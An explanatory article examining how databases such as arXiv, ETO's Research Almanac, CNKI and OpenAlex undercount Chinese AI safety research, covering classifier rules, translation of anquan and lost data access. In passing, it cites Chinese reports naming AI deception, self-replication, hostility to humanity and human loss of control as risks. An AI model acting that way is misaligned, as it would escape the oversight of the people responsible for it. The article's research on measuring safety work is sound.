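# What arXiv and English-Language Data Miss About Chinese AI Safety Work

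## How is Chinese AI safety work counted?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through accidents, misuse or behaviour their developers never intended. To estimate how much of it a country does, analysts usually count papers, so their answer depends on where they look.

Three collections matter most for counting Chinese work. arXiv is an open repository where researchers post papers, mostly in English and usually before peer review. CNKI (China National Knowledge Infrastructure) is a large commercial database of Chinese-language journals, theses and conference papers. The Merged Academic Corpus (MAC) is a combined database of scholarly articles kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). The MAC once included CNKI data, but CSET and ETO have lost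 that data. Most published comparisons of China with other countries use arXiv, the MAC or other English-language data, which here means any set of papers limited by its sources or filters to those with an English title or abstract.

No database of papers is complete. Its coverage rate is the share of existing work it holds, and a low rate doesn't necessarily distort comparisons. If a database held 60% of both American and Chinese safety papers, the ratio between the two countries would still be correct. If it held 60% of the American papers but 40% of the Chinese ones, China's output would look a third smaller relative to the United States' than it really is. This difference in rates is called differential coverage, and it can also occur between safety papers and other AI papers.

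### From work done to paper counted

A team at a Chinese company might want to test, before launch, whether a new chatbot will help a user plan a cyberattack. The test would add to the count of Chinese AI safety work only if the team ran it, someone wrote it up, the company released the text, a database indexed it, a reader or software recognised it as AI safety, and whoever was counting assigned it to China.

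Chinese companies do a lot of testing because the government requires it. Under rules of July 2023, developers of public chatbots and image generators must register them. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that studies and advises on AI safety, reports in its annual review *AI Safety in China* (2025) that 302 systems had been registered by the end of 2024. Registration involves testing the model on a bank of safety and security questions and giving regulators access to it before deployment. So hundreds of assessments took place, but they were prepared for officials rather than for journals.

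Grey literature, meaning reports, standards and white papers issued outside journals and conferences, is seldom indexed and may not appear in paper counts, even when it is long. One example is a 90-page report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, published in 2026 by TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report maps 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. Another example is a broad safety report issued in November 2025 by CAICT (the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology), a state research institute that tests AI models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* highlights CAICT's view that humans could lose control of very advanced AI, but that the near-term likelihood is low enough to make this a medium-to-low priority.

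A company can also test a model and write up the results without publishing them. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of them, and only nine of those had a result out by launch day. For 813 models it found no safety disclosure at all. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports these figures in a summary of a Reuters story and cautions that companies could have tested in private. Given the registration rules, some almost certainly did. The 3.6% is a disclosure rate and doesn't measure how much testing took place.

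Public reports are not always indexed in databases of scholarly articles. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is an outside evaluation that the Chinese developer DeepSeek commissioned. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek could not revise them. The report came out in November 2026 as a PDF on Concordia's website. Scholarly databases draw on journals, conferences and repositories, so they can miss a PDF on an organisation's own site, whatever language it is in.

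The next step is identifying which papers are about safety, and a count can wrongly include papers here as well as miss them. ETO trained a machine-learning model to pick safety articles out of the MAC, and *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO's blog post on the results, warns that the model sometimes produces false positives. Concordia AI uses a narrower definition and excludes papers that ETO would probably keep. A typical example is a study of how a small language model represents facts internally. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) lists few Chinese papers on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, partly because much of that work uses models too small to meet its criteria.

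The last step, assigning work to a country, requires judgement. Concordia's 2024 report includes a team at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, among its 11 key Chinese safety groups, but omits it from the chart of their locations because researchers based in the United States had done the work. Another of the 11 is Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's laboratory in Beijing. But ETO's table of leading organisations lists Microsoft only once, under the United States, with 326 safety articles.

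Losses compound from one step to the next. If 90% of safety work survived each of the five steps after the work itself, 59% would reach the final total. The real rates surely vary between steps. For company testing, the SemiAnalysis figures suggest that the release step alone removes far more than 10%.

### ETO's Research Almanac

Analysts who compare countries most often use the Research Almanac, a public set of statistics that ETO draws from the MAC. For 2019–2024, ETO counts 11,829 AI safety articles with at least one author from an American organisation and 6,772 with at least one from a Chinese organisation. Those are 21% and 12% of the world total, which works out to about 56,000 articles. Chinese output grew by 365% over the period and American output by 66%. Among the most cited tenth of articles, the American lead is proportionally slightly wider, at 1,643 to 916.

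An article with authors in both countries counts once for each, so the two shares overlap and can't be added to get a combined 33%. The ten leading countries account for only about 56% of the implied total, even with joint papers counted more than once. The rest is work from countries outside the top ten and work that ETO could not place, since some articles have no information about where their authors work.

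ETO deliberately defines AI safety broadly, to include safety, security and related concerns. An earlier ETO post, *The state of global AI safety research*, highlights themes including algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning (planting corrupt examples in a model's training data). Even under this definition, safety makes up only about 2% of AI research worldwide. Chinese authors are less prominent in safety than in AI as a whole. China's safety share (the percentage of a country's AI papers that are about AI safety) is also lower than the American one, at least among papers with English titles or abstracts.

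The three releases of the Almanac figures look like a time series, and it is tempting to read them as one:

| Period | AI safety articles worldwide | With a US author | With a Chinese author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (implied) | 21% | 12% |

The apparent fall in the American lead, from more than three to one to less than two to one in two updates, may not be real. The American count dropped from about 13,500 articles (30% of 45,000) to 11,829 in the next release. It should have risen, because moving the window forward a year drops 2018 and adds 2024, and American output was growing. A change in the classifier, the corpus or the records of authors' affiliations is a likelier explanation than a real decline. ETO calls its numbers "fuzzy estimates" and gives little weight to small changes between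 releases. The fall in the American share is not small, but it should be treated with the same caution.

### Concordia AI's monthly count

Concordia AI measures how much safety work Chinese researchers do on the most advanced systems. Its latest report, *State of AI Safety in China (2026)*, came out on 14 July 2026, according to the archive of its *AI Safety in China* newsletter. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites the report for 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026, compared with around 36 in June 2025. The report also identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Lab contributed to roughly one paper in ten.

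Under the selection rules in its 2024 edition, Concordia AI included preprints and published papers if Chinese authors had contributed substantially and the research concerned frontier models, mainly large general-purpose models and AI models for scientific research. Concordia acknowledged that this rule excludes many safety-relevant papers on smaller models, but accepted this to keep the list clearly defined. It sorted the papers into alignment (making a model's aims and behaviour beneficial), robustness (resistance to attack and disturbance), monitoring, and the wider risks that it calls systemic safety. It counted a group as key if at least one of its researchers was among the last two or three names, where the person who guided the research usually appears, on three or more of the papers.

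The phrase "substantial contribution" leaves room for judgement. When Concordia AI updated the database at the end of 2024, it described the contents as papers by Chinese institutions. That is a slightly different test, because a Chinese researcher at an American university might pass one and fail the other. The update counted about seven papers a month in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024. Compared with the newer figures, these suggest steep growth, provided the 2026 edition kept the earlier rules. However, the older numbers are monthly averages over a full year, while 36 and 57 are counts for single months, and researchers tend to post papers in bursts around conference deadlines. It is hard to doubt that output has grown, but the 58% rise between June 2025 and April 2026 is much weaker evidence of how fast.

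### Why the two counts do not combine

The Almanac's 6,772 Chinese articles over 72 months average 94 a month. Concordia found 18 a month in 2024, when the Almanac's monthly figure must have been well above its average because Chinese output was growing so fast. The counts differ by at least a factor of five, but both could be right because they cover different kinds of work. For example, a paper on gender bias in a small image classifier belongs in the Almanac's count but not in Concordia's.

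Adding the ETO and Concordia counts would count some papers twice, since a study of how to get past a large model's safeguards can qualify for both. Dividing one count by the other would also mislead. ETO counts an article as Chinese if even one author has a Chinese affiliation, while Concordia requires a substantial Chinese contribution, and the Almanac totals cover six years while Concordia's latest figures cover one month. Concordia's series also has no American counterpart compiled under the same rules, so comparing its 57 papers for April 2026 with an American number would not give a meaningful ratio. The series can show change within China, but the Almanac is better for comparing countries, though its American figures are uncertain.

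### Safety, security and *anquan*

Both organisations also had to decide how to handle the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". By Concordia AI's definitions, the English term "AI safety" means protecting people from the harmful consequences of AI, such as accidents and misuse, and "AI security" means protecting AI systems from attack and compromise. The Chinese term 人工智能安全 (AI *anquan*) covers both.

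Translators differ in how they render *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security". Concordia AI writes "AI safety/security" where the meaning is unclear, and Ding does the same for the title of a CAICT report in issue #343 of *ChinAI*, a newsletter of translations from Chinese. Official translations have changed over time. In July 2024 a plenum of the Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems for AI *anquan*, and Concordia AI noticed that the English version used "safety" where some earlier documents had used "security". A count based on English keywords would have classified such documents differently before and after the change, even though the Chinese term stayed the same.

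The word also covers political control of content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a set of sample test questions written partly by a body that played a key role in drafting a national standard. Some test whether a model identifies advocating human rights as something that can threaten state power. Others concern Taiwan's democratisation and the danger of negative foreign opinion about China. Few researchers outside China would classify these questions as AI safety.

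Such material is often mixed with other safety work, which makes it hard to discard. The TC260 document behind the registration tests deals mostly with breaches of core socialist values, discrimination and commercial violations, but Concordia AI notes that it also refers to long-term risks such as deceptive behaviour and self-replication. A benchmark that CAICT and an industry alliance launched in April 2024 combines data security and content security with questions that test a model for hostility to humanity. Concordia's narrow list also includes a mixed benchmark, FLAMES from Shanghai AI Lab, which tests standard harmlessness alongside Chinese values such as harmony.

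ETO avoids part of the difficulty by counting safety and security together for every country. Concordia excludes data security, the protection of model files and the physical security of AI facilities, but includes attacks on a model's robustness and the use of AI for hacking. Either approach can work if the counter applies it to both countries. But someone who compared a CNKI search for 人工智能安全 with an English-language count of "AI safety" would be counting safety, security and content control for China and only safety for the United States. This would overstate China's output, even before correcting for missing papers.

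## Why do English-language databases miss Chinese papers?

ETO's Research Almanac can miss a paper by Chinese researchers for two reasons. The paper may not be in any of the databases that feed the MAC, the corpus ETO uses for its counts. Or it may be in the MAC but have no English title or abstract, and ETO's software needs at least one of these to label a paper as AI research.

### How the MAC lost CNKI

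Around mid-2023, CSET listed six sources for its corpus in a guide to measuring national research output. Three were large international indexes: Dimensions, Web of Science and Microsoft Academic Graph. The others were arXiv, Papers with Code (a free site for machine-learning papers) and CNKI, which CSET received through the distributor East View. ETO's *Documentation* for the current MAC lists five: The Lens, arXiv, Papers with Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. None of these specialises in Chinese journals. ETO warns that many Chinese publications appear only in China-based journals that these sources don't cover. It adds that earlier versions of the corpus covered such journals better, but that ETO and many other organisations outside China can no longer get the data.

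The change log at the end of the documentation has two entries that mention new or updated data sources, dated 22 November 2023 and 16 October 2025. Neither names CNKI. ETO dropped Web of Science in the 2025 update, according to its post *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*. ETO therefore probably removed CNKI in the 2023 update, a few months after CSET had still listed it. That date is an inference, and new CNKI records may have stopped arriving before ETO removed the old ones.

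ETO attributes the loss to Chinese policies that made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain. CSET's own work may have contributed to the loss. CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid on Chinese Data* recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing had tightened foreign access to open databases partly because American think tank reports alarmed it. The newspaper mentioned CSET among those think tanks, for its use of CNKI and other open sources. CSET confirmed that it was notified in March 2023 of changes to its CNKI access.

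Librarians left the clearest public record of the restrictions. According to *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023), signed by the Council on East Asian Libraries and three other library groups, China's internet regulator imposed new oversight requirements on CNKI in March 2023. From 1 April, CNKI suspended full-text downloads of dissertations, conference proceedings, patents and statistics. HKBU Library's *Access to certain CNKI databases suspended from 1 April 2023* (2023), a notice from Hong Kong Baptist University, gives the vendor's explanation that CNKI had to comply with rules on cross-border data transfers that took effect in September 2022. The terms evidently varied between customers, because the Hong Kong library expected to keep access to dissertations.

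CNKI limited access to part of its journal collection after an antitrust investigation, begun in May 2022, raised copyright issues. The librarians also asked CNKI to stop deleting index entries for material it had withdrawn. For anyone counting papers, those deletions are worse than blocked downloads, because you can count an article you can't download as long as it has an index entry. Without the entry, a foreign researcher can't tell that the article exists.

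CNKI later lifted most of the suspension. The California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024) reports that access began returning in mid-March 2024 and that the University of California should have all its suspended databases back. East View's *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023), updated in April 2024, lists theses, conference proceedings and Chinese standards among the restored material. Most journal articles had stayed available throughout, except those CNKI took down for copyright review.

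But a library subscription lets a person search and download articles one at a time. To rebuild the MAC's Chinese coverage, ETO would need millions of machine-readable records and a licence to merge them with other data, which the return of library access did not restore. The April 2023 suspension also cannot fully explain the loss, because it did not affect the journals database, and journals are the main thing the MAC now lacks. CSET's own data supply must have changed too.

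Ex Libris, a company that supplies library software, has a similar difficulty. It tells customers in its *CNKI* notice that CNKI is not currently providing metadata (titles, authors and similar details) for Ex Libris' catalogues, but is considering how it could. Ex Libris gives no reason, so the cause may be commercial or technical and unrelated to Chinese regulation.

### What the international databases hold

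CNKI would be hard to replace. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* (2023) cites an estimate that it holds more than 90% of scholarly publications from China. Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* puts its share of Chinese-language academic literature at 95%, with more than 8,500 periodicals. The two percentages are shares of different totals, because Chinese publishers also produce journals in English.

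Web of Science and its main commercial rival, Scopus, are both "largely biased towards English-language publications", according to *Evaluating the linguistic coverage of OpenAlex*. OpenAlex, launched in 2022, was meant to be more inclusive, but researchers are still assessing the quality of its records. It evidently hasn't closed the gap, since it is now one of the MAC's main sources and ETO still warns of missing Chinese journals.

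The MAC lost about 7% of its publications, or around 20 million, when Web of Science was removed in October 2025. ETO found the loss "relatively uniform across regions and fields". If Web of Science had been the corpus's only source for many Chinese journals, China's total should have fallen noticeably more than other countries'. This is a rough test, because ETO did not publish a separate figure for China. The loss also includes only articles that no other source held, so it doesn't show how many Chinese journals Web of Science covers in total.

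The mix of languages in the MAC also suggests gaps in its Chinese coverage. According to ETO, Chinese is the most common language in academic publishing after English. But in the MAC, Japanese is second to English among titles, at 5%, and Chinese is second only among abstracts, at 3%. The corpus covers every field and period, so part of the explanation could be that Japanese libraries digitised more old material. Even so, these percentages are hard to reconcile with good coverage of Chinese journals.

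All this evidence is indirect. Measuring how many Chinese articles OpenAlex, Web of Science, Scopus or Dimensions covers requires taking an independent list, such as a random sample from CNKI, and searching the database for each article. Even then, the rate for all subjects might differ from the rate for AI safety, because a database could include most Chinese computer science journals but few Chinese journals on law or public administration, or the reverse.

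### The English-only rule

ETO starts from arXiv to find AI papers in the MAC, a corpus of more than 280 million articles. Authors who post on arXiv tag their papers by subject, and arXiv's editors correct the tags where necessary. ETO used these tagged papers to train a model that predicts from a title and abstract whether an article is about AI. It trained similar models for computer vision, language processing and robotics, and also counts as AI any article those models flag. It then ran the models on all other articles in the MAC from 2010 onwards that had an English title or abstract. ETO therefore recognises AI research in a Chinese engineering journal by its resemblance to papers on arXiv.

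ETO's *Documentation* for a related dataset, which adds the same labels to OpenAlex records, says that the AI label is "null" when neither the title nor the abstract is in English, meaning that no model was run on the article. The AI safety label is null for any article without a positive AI label. A paper about aligning language models written entirely in Chinese is therefore unclassified rather than rejected. ETO's published totals omit both unclassified and rejected papers because they count only positive labels.

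The rule applies to the language of the title and abstract, whatever language the paper itself is in. For example, if a university team publishes an article in Chinese on attacks against image classifiers and the journal prints an English abstract, the article can count as long as OpenAlex includes the journal and the abstract, because ETO's models can process it. So although ETO describes the Almanac as covering "English-language" research, it may include articles that someone who knows only English can't read.

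Whether a search finds a paper also depends on what the database records, not only on what the journal prints. About 51% of articles in the MAC have no abstract in any language. For a Chinese paper without an abstract, the model can use only the English title, which is perhaps a dozen words, and only if the source supplied one.

The two filters may overlap, so their effects can't simply be multiplied. Suppose, using invented figures, that the MAC's sources held 40% of Chinese-language safety papers and that 70% of all such papers had English abstracts. If the two were unrelated, 28% would reach the classifier. But journals that seek foreign readers are probably more likely both to print English abstracts and to get into international databases. If every indexed paper had an English abstract, 40% would reach the classifier. A study of English abstracts alone, or of indexing alone, therefore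 could not establish how much the Almanac misses. In this example, ETO could also gain little by dropping the language rule and keeping its present sources, since 60% of the papers would still be absent.

ETO has the English-only rule partly because it considers translating every title and abstract too expensive. It has fully translated only the names of funding organisations. For two newer topics, large language models and chip design, ETO has replaced the trained classifier with prompts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gemini can read Chinese, but ETO kept the English-only rule.

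### Inside the AI safety classifier

A second model then classifies the papers labeled as AI by whether they are about safety. ETO first defined safety research as work that focuses on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real conditions, with few harmful side effects. This covers robustness, alignment with human intentions, monitoring, bias, and explainability. It normally excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning and the use of AI to solve safety problems elsewhere, such as detecting network intrusions. Public policy research is less likely to qualify, even when it discusses AI safety.

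ETO staff then collected articles that might meet the definition from the AI papers in the MAC and from relevant conferences, workshops and repositories. They read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety or not. To test how consistently people could apply the definition, other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of the same articles. The two sets of labels agreed on 75% of them. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, since two readers who each marked half the articles as safety at random would still agree on about half.

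Because 2,806 examples are few for training a model, ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and used a method called weak supervision. Staff wrote 83 simple rules for judging whether an article was about safety. Sixty-nine checked the title, abstract, venue or year of publication for particular words, text patterns or dates. The other 14 used groups of articles with similar vocabulary. On average, about five rules applied to each article, and the rules conflicted on roughly a tenth of the articles. ETO combined the rules' results into approximate labels and trained a logistic regression model to reproduce them.

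It tested the model on articles it had set aside. Precision, the share of flagged articles that human readers had also marked as safety, was 73.1%. Recall, the share of human-marked safety articles that the model found, was 79.8%. In a total count, the wrongly flagged articles partly offset the missed ones. For every 100 real safety articles, the model would flag about 109, of which 80 would be right and 29 wrong.

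That calculation holds only if the model does equally well across the whole corpus, which is doubtful. Combined with another score that ETO reports, an average over both categories, the figures imply that about 31% of the test articles were about safety and that the model wrongly flagged about 13% of the rest. ETO flags only around 2% of all AI research articles, so the error rate across the field must be far lower than 13%. The test set evidently contained an unusual number of borderline cases. Precision on ordinary AI papers could be higher than 73.1%, because the model wrongly flags a smaller share of them, or lower, because safety papers are much rarer among them.

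The scores don't measure how much Chinese-language safety work is missed. Recall is the share of safety articles in the test set that the classifier finds, and the test set excludes articles that never reach the classifier. Suppose Chinese groups wrote 1,000 safety papers and 600 had English titles or abstracts in the MAC's sources. A model with 79.8% recall would find 479 of them, or 48% of the 1,000. If only 100 papers had reached the classifier, it would find 80, but ETO would still report a recall of 79.8%.

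Running the same model on Chinese text would not solve this, because rules built around English words do not match Chinese characters. Translation would help but might introduce errors. English abstracts in which Chinese authors translate *anquan* as "security" could already be harder for keyword rules to recognise. ETO has not published separate scores for papers from China, so it is unclear whether this effect exists or how large it is.

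ETO's definition could also be hard to apply to some Chinese papers. Its annotators assume that developers don't intend their systems to do things that are illegal or that a reasonable outsider would condemn. This rule works well for a self-driving car that hits pedestrians, but it is much less clear for a chatbot that discusses a subject banned in China, because the guidance doesn't specify whose law or whose idea of a reasonable outsider applies. Better Chinese coverage would bring in more articles like this, and the annotators' agreement on them might be lower than the current 75%.

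### Errors in assigning countries

Papers that get through both filters must still be linked to a country. ETO could not find a country for 28% of the distinct organisations in the MAC, although these may be mostly small organisations with few articles. In October 2025 it replaced its suppliers' records of authors' employers with its own, adding more than 3.5 million links between papers and countries. The new system also corrected errors, which lowered some countries' totals.

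ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the 2019–2024 figures use the new records. That may help explain why the American safety count fell 12% between the last two releases, since the loss of Web of Science would have contributed only about 7%.

Language differences can also inflate totals. ETO merges duplicate records partly by comparing titles and abstracts. If one database lists a paper in Chinese and another lists it in English, ETO has to match the records on other details, and when those are missing, it may count the paper twice. This affects the Almanac only if both records get an AI label, so the English-only rule probably prevents most double counting.

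### Our World in Data's changed description

Many people see these figures through Our World in Data, a website that charts global statistics. Its series on AI publications covers all AI research, not only safety, and uses the data behind ETO's Country Activity Tracker, a public tool for comparing countries. ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics* explains that this data comes from the MAC.

Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025), which used data last updated in April 2025, carried the description "English- and Chinese-language scholarly publications". Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) used the same wording for data downloaded on 22 October 2025. Our World in Data still used this wording on 17 April 2026 but had removed it by 30 April. The description in its *Annual scholarly publications on artificial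 intelligence* (2026) limits the series to articles with an English title or abstract and notes that the sources omit many Chinese journals.

The old description was out of date well before Our World in Data corrected it in April 2026, and the dates suggest that Chinese-language papers had also dropped out of the data before then. ETO had made both of its recorded changes to the MAC's sources by October 2025, when CNKI had probably been missing for almost two years. The English-only rule also seems to be older than the new wording, because ETO applied it in its OpenAlex dataset, whose change log shows a single release, in April 2024.

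Our World in Data loaded new figures on 27 April 2026, extending the series to 2024, so the values for individual years may have changed too. ETO regularly adds late papers and corrects affiliations, and either can change these values. Its change logs contain no sign that it removed a Chinese source that spring. The conclusion that only the description of language coverage changed is based on these dates, and comparing China's totals year by year in the two downloads would be a stronger test.

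The old wording was partly true, since Chinese-language papers with English abstracts could still count, but it gave readers no reason to suspect that China's total was too low. However, ETO's *Documentation* for the Country Activity Tracker warns that the tool's mainly English-language sources miss many Chinese publications. The tool's front page, ETO's *CAT* (2025), was last updated on 11 December 2025 and still credited Web of Science as a source, about two months after ETO announced its removal. To know what one of these series covers, readers have to check the MAC's source list and change log against the date the data was downloaded.

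## What is in the Chinese-language journals?

While CSET still had CNKI's records, it could count AI papers with and without the Chinese-language literature. CSET had added CNKI for a broader view of AI research, and warned that its totals might differ from those of analysts who used mainly English sources. The difference can change which country leads. State of AI (2022), an annual review of the field, reports that American authors published more AI papers than Chinese authors in 2022. Its next slide includes CNKI and shows Chinese institutions with 4.5 times the output of American institutions since 2010. The first figure covers one year and the second more than a decade, so CNKI may not explain the whole reversal.

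### Two counts of the same year

*Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) and *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), two editions of Stanford University's annual AI Index, allow a closer comparison. Both took their publication counts from CSET's corpus, which had the same six sources each time, including CNKI, and both reported figures for 2021. CSET searched for AI papers using only a classifier for English text for the 2022 edition, and added a search for a set of Chinese keywords for the 2023 edition.

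| AI publications in 2021 | English classifier only | Chinese keywords added |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 334,500 | 496,000 |
| Journal articles | 172,100 | 293,500 |
| Conference papers | 71,900 | 85,100 |
| Repository papers | 56,700 | 65,200 |
| Theses | 1,100 | 29,900 |
| Chinese journal articles for each American one | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Chinese conference papers for each American one | 1.6 | 1.5 |

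The total rose by 48%, but the Chinese keywords account for only part of that. Databases take months to collect a year's records, so the 2021 figures were incomplete when the earlier edition came out. Conference and repository papers, which are mostly in English, rose by 18% and 15%. If late records raised every category by about that much, the Chinese keywords would account for the remaining 100,000 to 110,000 papers, or roughly a fifth of the new total. The records for 2010 should have been complete in both editions, yet that year's total rose from about 162,000 to about 200,000, so the Chinese search again seems to have added about a fifth of the new total.

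The extra papers are almost entirely journal articles and theses. China's lead over the United States in journal articles widened from 2.3:1 to 4.0:1, while its lead in conference papers narrowed slightly. The number of theses rose 26-fold, presumably because CNKI holds Chinese theses in bulk and none of the other five sources specialises in American ones. Comparisons between countries using data like these should probably exclude theses.

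The Chinese search also used a cruder test of what counts as AI. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) compared four methods CSET used to find AI papers, including a keyword search with 104 English terms and 35 Chinese ones. On arXiv, the keywords found only 62% of the papers tagged as AI, and 21% of the papers they picked out were about something else. In CSET's full corpus, the English classifier flagged only 55% of the papers the keywords had found. So some of the extra papers in the AI Index may have had English abstracts that the classifier had already rejected. CSET did not test the Chinese keywords directly on Chinese papers. The true addition could be smaller than a fifth if the Chinese keywords brought in many irrelevant papers, or larger if they missed as many AI papers as the English ones did.

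### Chinese papers with English abstracts

Data from Schoeberl and colleagues suggest that ETO's Almanac misses more Chinese papers because it lacks their journals than because of its English-only rule. Their figures cover publications since 2010 that cite another publication or have been cited themselves. Of the AI papers identified by keyword, 26% had a title or abstract in Chinese and 96% had one in English. At least 22% must have had both, so at least about 85% of the papers with Chinese text would have passed an English-only rule.

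The English classifier flagged 2.7 million papers in the same corpus. About 19% of them, or roughly 515,000, also had Chinese text. ETO's language rule would still allow such papers, but the MAC no longer includes the ones that only CNKI supplied.

East View, CNKI's distributor, includes one example in its leaflet *Rapid Developments in AI Research*. In June 2021, researchers at Hangzhou Dianzi University, Zhejiang University and the University of Plymouth published a survey of AI in 5G networks. The full text is in Chinese, but CNKI provides an English index entry and abstract.

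Uncited papers may have less English text. CSET's classifier found hardly any theses before the Chinese keywords were available, so most thesis records probably contained no usable English. Many journal articles also go uncited, and the 85% figure doesn't cover them unless they cite something.

### Why raw search results exaggerate

Researchers without CSET's data have mostly compared search results. Ish, Lohn and Curriden of the RAND Corporation counted papers in Scopus for *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2019) and acknowledged that their method missed everything not written in English. To gauge the gap, they searched CNKI for 机器学习 ("machine learning") in August 2019. They got 10,733 results, compared with 4,365 Scopus articles that had "machine learning" in the title, abstract or keywords and at least one author affiliated with a Chinese institution.

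The CNKI results outnumber those in Scopus by about 2.5 to one, but Ish and colleagues inferred only "rough parity" between China's English and Chinese literatures. They added that Qingnan Xie and Richard Freeman had found the same for scientific articles in general. Parity in machine learning would mean that only about 41% of the CNKI results are papers comparable to those in Scopus.

A discount of that size is plausible. CNKI holds theses, newspaper articles and conference papers as well as journals, and a search for a fashionable phrase also returns articles that mention it in passing or apply an off-the-shelf method to a topic such as crop yields. Some teams publish the same result in Chinese and English, so adding the two totals would count it twice.

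The AI material on CNKI is mixed. In 2021 East View counted nearly 167,000 AI-related journal articles there, along with 27,000 theses and dissertations, 37,000 patents, 4,000 conference papers and 3,000 newspaper articles. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research, had supported almost 9,300 articles. That is less than 6% of the journal total, although the leaflet also gives the foundation's share as 40%, perhaps counting only articles that name a funder. Three of the five most prolific AI authors worked at Tencent, the company behind WeChat, which fits patents or trade articles better than academic research. East View sells access to CNKI, so it has a commercial reason to give large totals.

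The counts also depend on the search terms. East View counted just over 4,700 AI publications for June 2021, including patents, or about 56,000 a year at that rate. The AI Index comparison implies at least 100,000 extra papers for 2021, excluding patents. CSET used 35 Chinese keywords, and a list that includes techniques and applications will find far more than a search for "artificial intelligence" alone.

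### What OpenAlex has held since 2016

Most of these comparisons are several years old, and CSET can't repeat its own without CNKI. The best later evidence concerns OpenAlex, one of the MAC's five current sources. In *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025) try to explain why the number of papers from Chinese institutions that OpenAlex labels as English rose steeply until it matched the American number in 2011, then fell sharply until 2016. The other nine leading countries show no such swings, and China's totals in Web of Science and Scopus grew steadily over the same years.

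Zheng and colleagues first checked whether OpenAlex had wrongly placed foreign institutions in China. They identified 301 Chinese institutions with papers in 2011 but none in 2016, looked up the 50 with the most papers, and found that all 50 were in China. They then found 4,506 journals that had papers in OpenAlex from 2011 but none from 2016. Those journals supplied about 41% of China's papers in 2011, and 92% of those papers came from CNKI. When the researchers removed all CNKI records, the rise and fall disappeared.

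From 2003 to 2011, CNKI supplied 60–70% of China's papers in OpenAlex. Its share dropped to 35% in 2014 and to under 2% in 2016. When the researchers opened a random sample of the CNKI papers that OpenAlex had labelled as English, 99% were in Chinese. OpenAlex determines a paper's language from its title and abstract, so these errors are further evidence that Chinese articles often come with English abstracts.

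These figures also roughly indicate the relative size of the two literatures. In 2003–2011, OpenAlex had between 1.5 and 2.3 CNKI papers for every other paper from China, even though it included only part of CNKI. For Tsinghua and Peking, two leading universities, OpenAlex included a low and erratic share of the Chinese journal articles listed in CNKI. The ratio covers all subjects and is probably lower today because China's output in the mainly English indexes has grown greatly.

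The years after 2016 matter most for AI safety because ETO's current figures cover 2019–2024. Zheng and colleagues found only 5,140 papers labelled as Chinese in OpenAlex for 2000–2023, and just 46 of them came from CNKI. From 2016 onwards, OpenAlex counts almost the same number of English-language papers from China as Web of Science and Scopus do, so it adds almost nothing from Chinese-language journals for these years. Restoring Web of Science to ETO's data would not fill the gap. *Does the Web of Science Accurately Represent Chinese Scientific Performance?* (2018) cites a 2014 finding that Web of Science excluded more than 97% of Chinese-language scholarly journals.

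*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) uses OpenAlex data and splits credit for each joint paper among the countries involved. By this measure, China's share of AI publications rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025, while the combined share of the United States and the European Union fell from over 57% to under 25%. The 36% is essentially a share of English-language research, and including Chinese journals would raise it. The trend is less reliable than the endpoint, because CNKI papers could have raised China's share in the 2000s and then dropped out of the data.

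### Chinese writing on AI *anquan*

No published study appears to have measured how many AI safety papers the Chinese-language journals contain, or what share of them is missing from English-language data. The rough estimate of a fifth for AI research as a whole can't be assumed to hold for safety, because safety makes up only about 2% of that research. Chinese safety researchers could write almost entirely in English, or mostly in Chinese, without noticeably changing the overall figure.

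Chinese scholars have surveyed several related subjects, often with CiteSpace, a program that maps which keywords appear together. They usually include only articles from "core journals", the more selective titles on lists that Chinese institutions use to judge quality, so their totals are far smaller than raw CNKI results. *基于CiteSpace的国内生成式人工智能研究可视化分析* (2025), a study of Chinese research on generative AI, found 486 core-journal articles. It sorted their topics into basic technology, applications and the governance of risk, and listed data security, "agile governance" and higher education among the popular ones. Risk is clearly a major subject in these journals, but a keyword map doesn't show how many of the papers are about safety.

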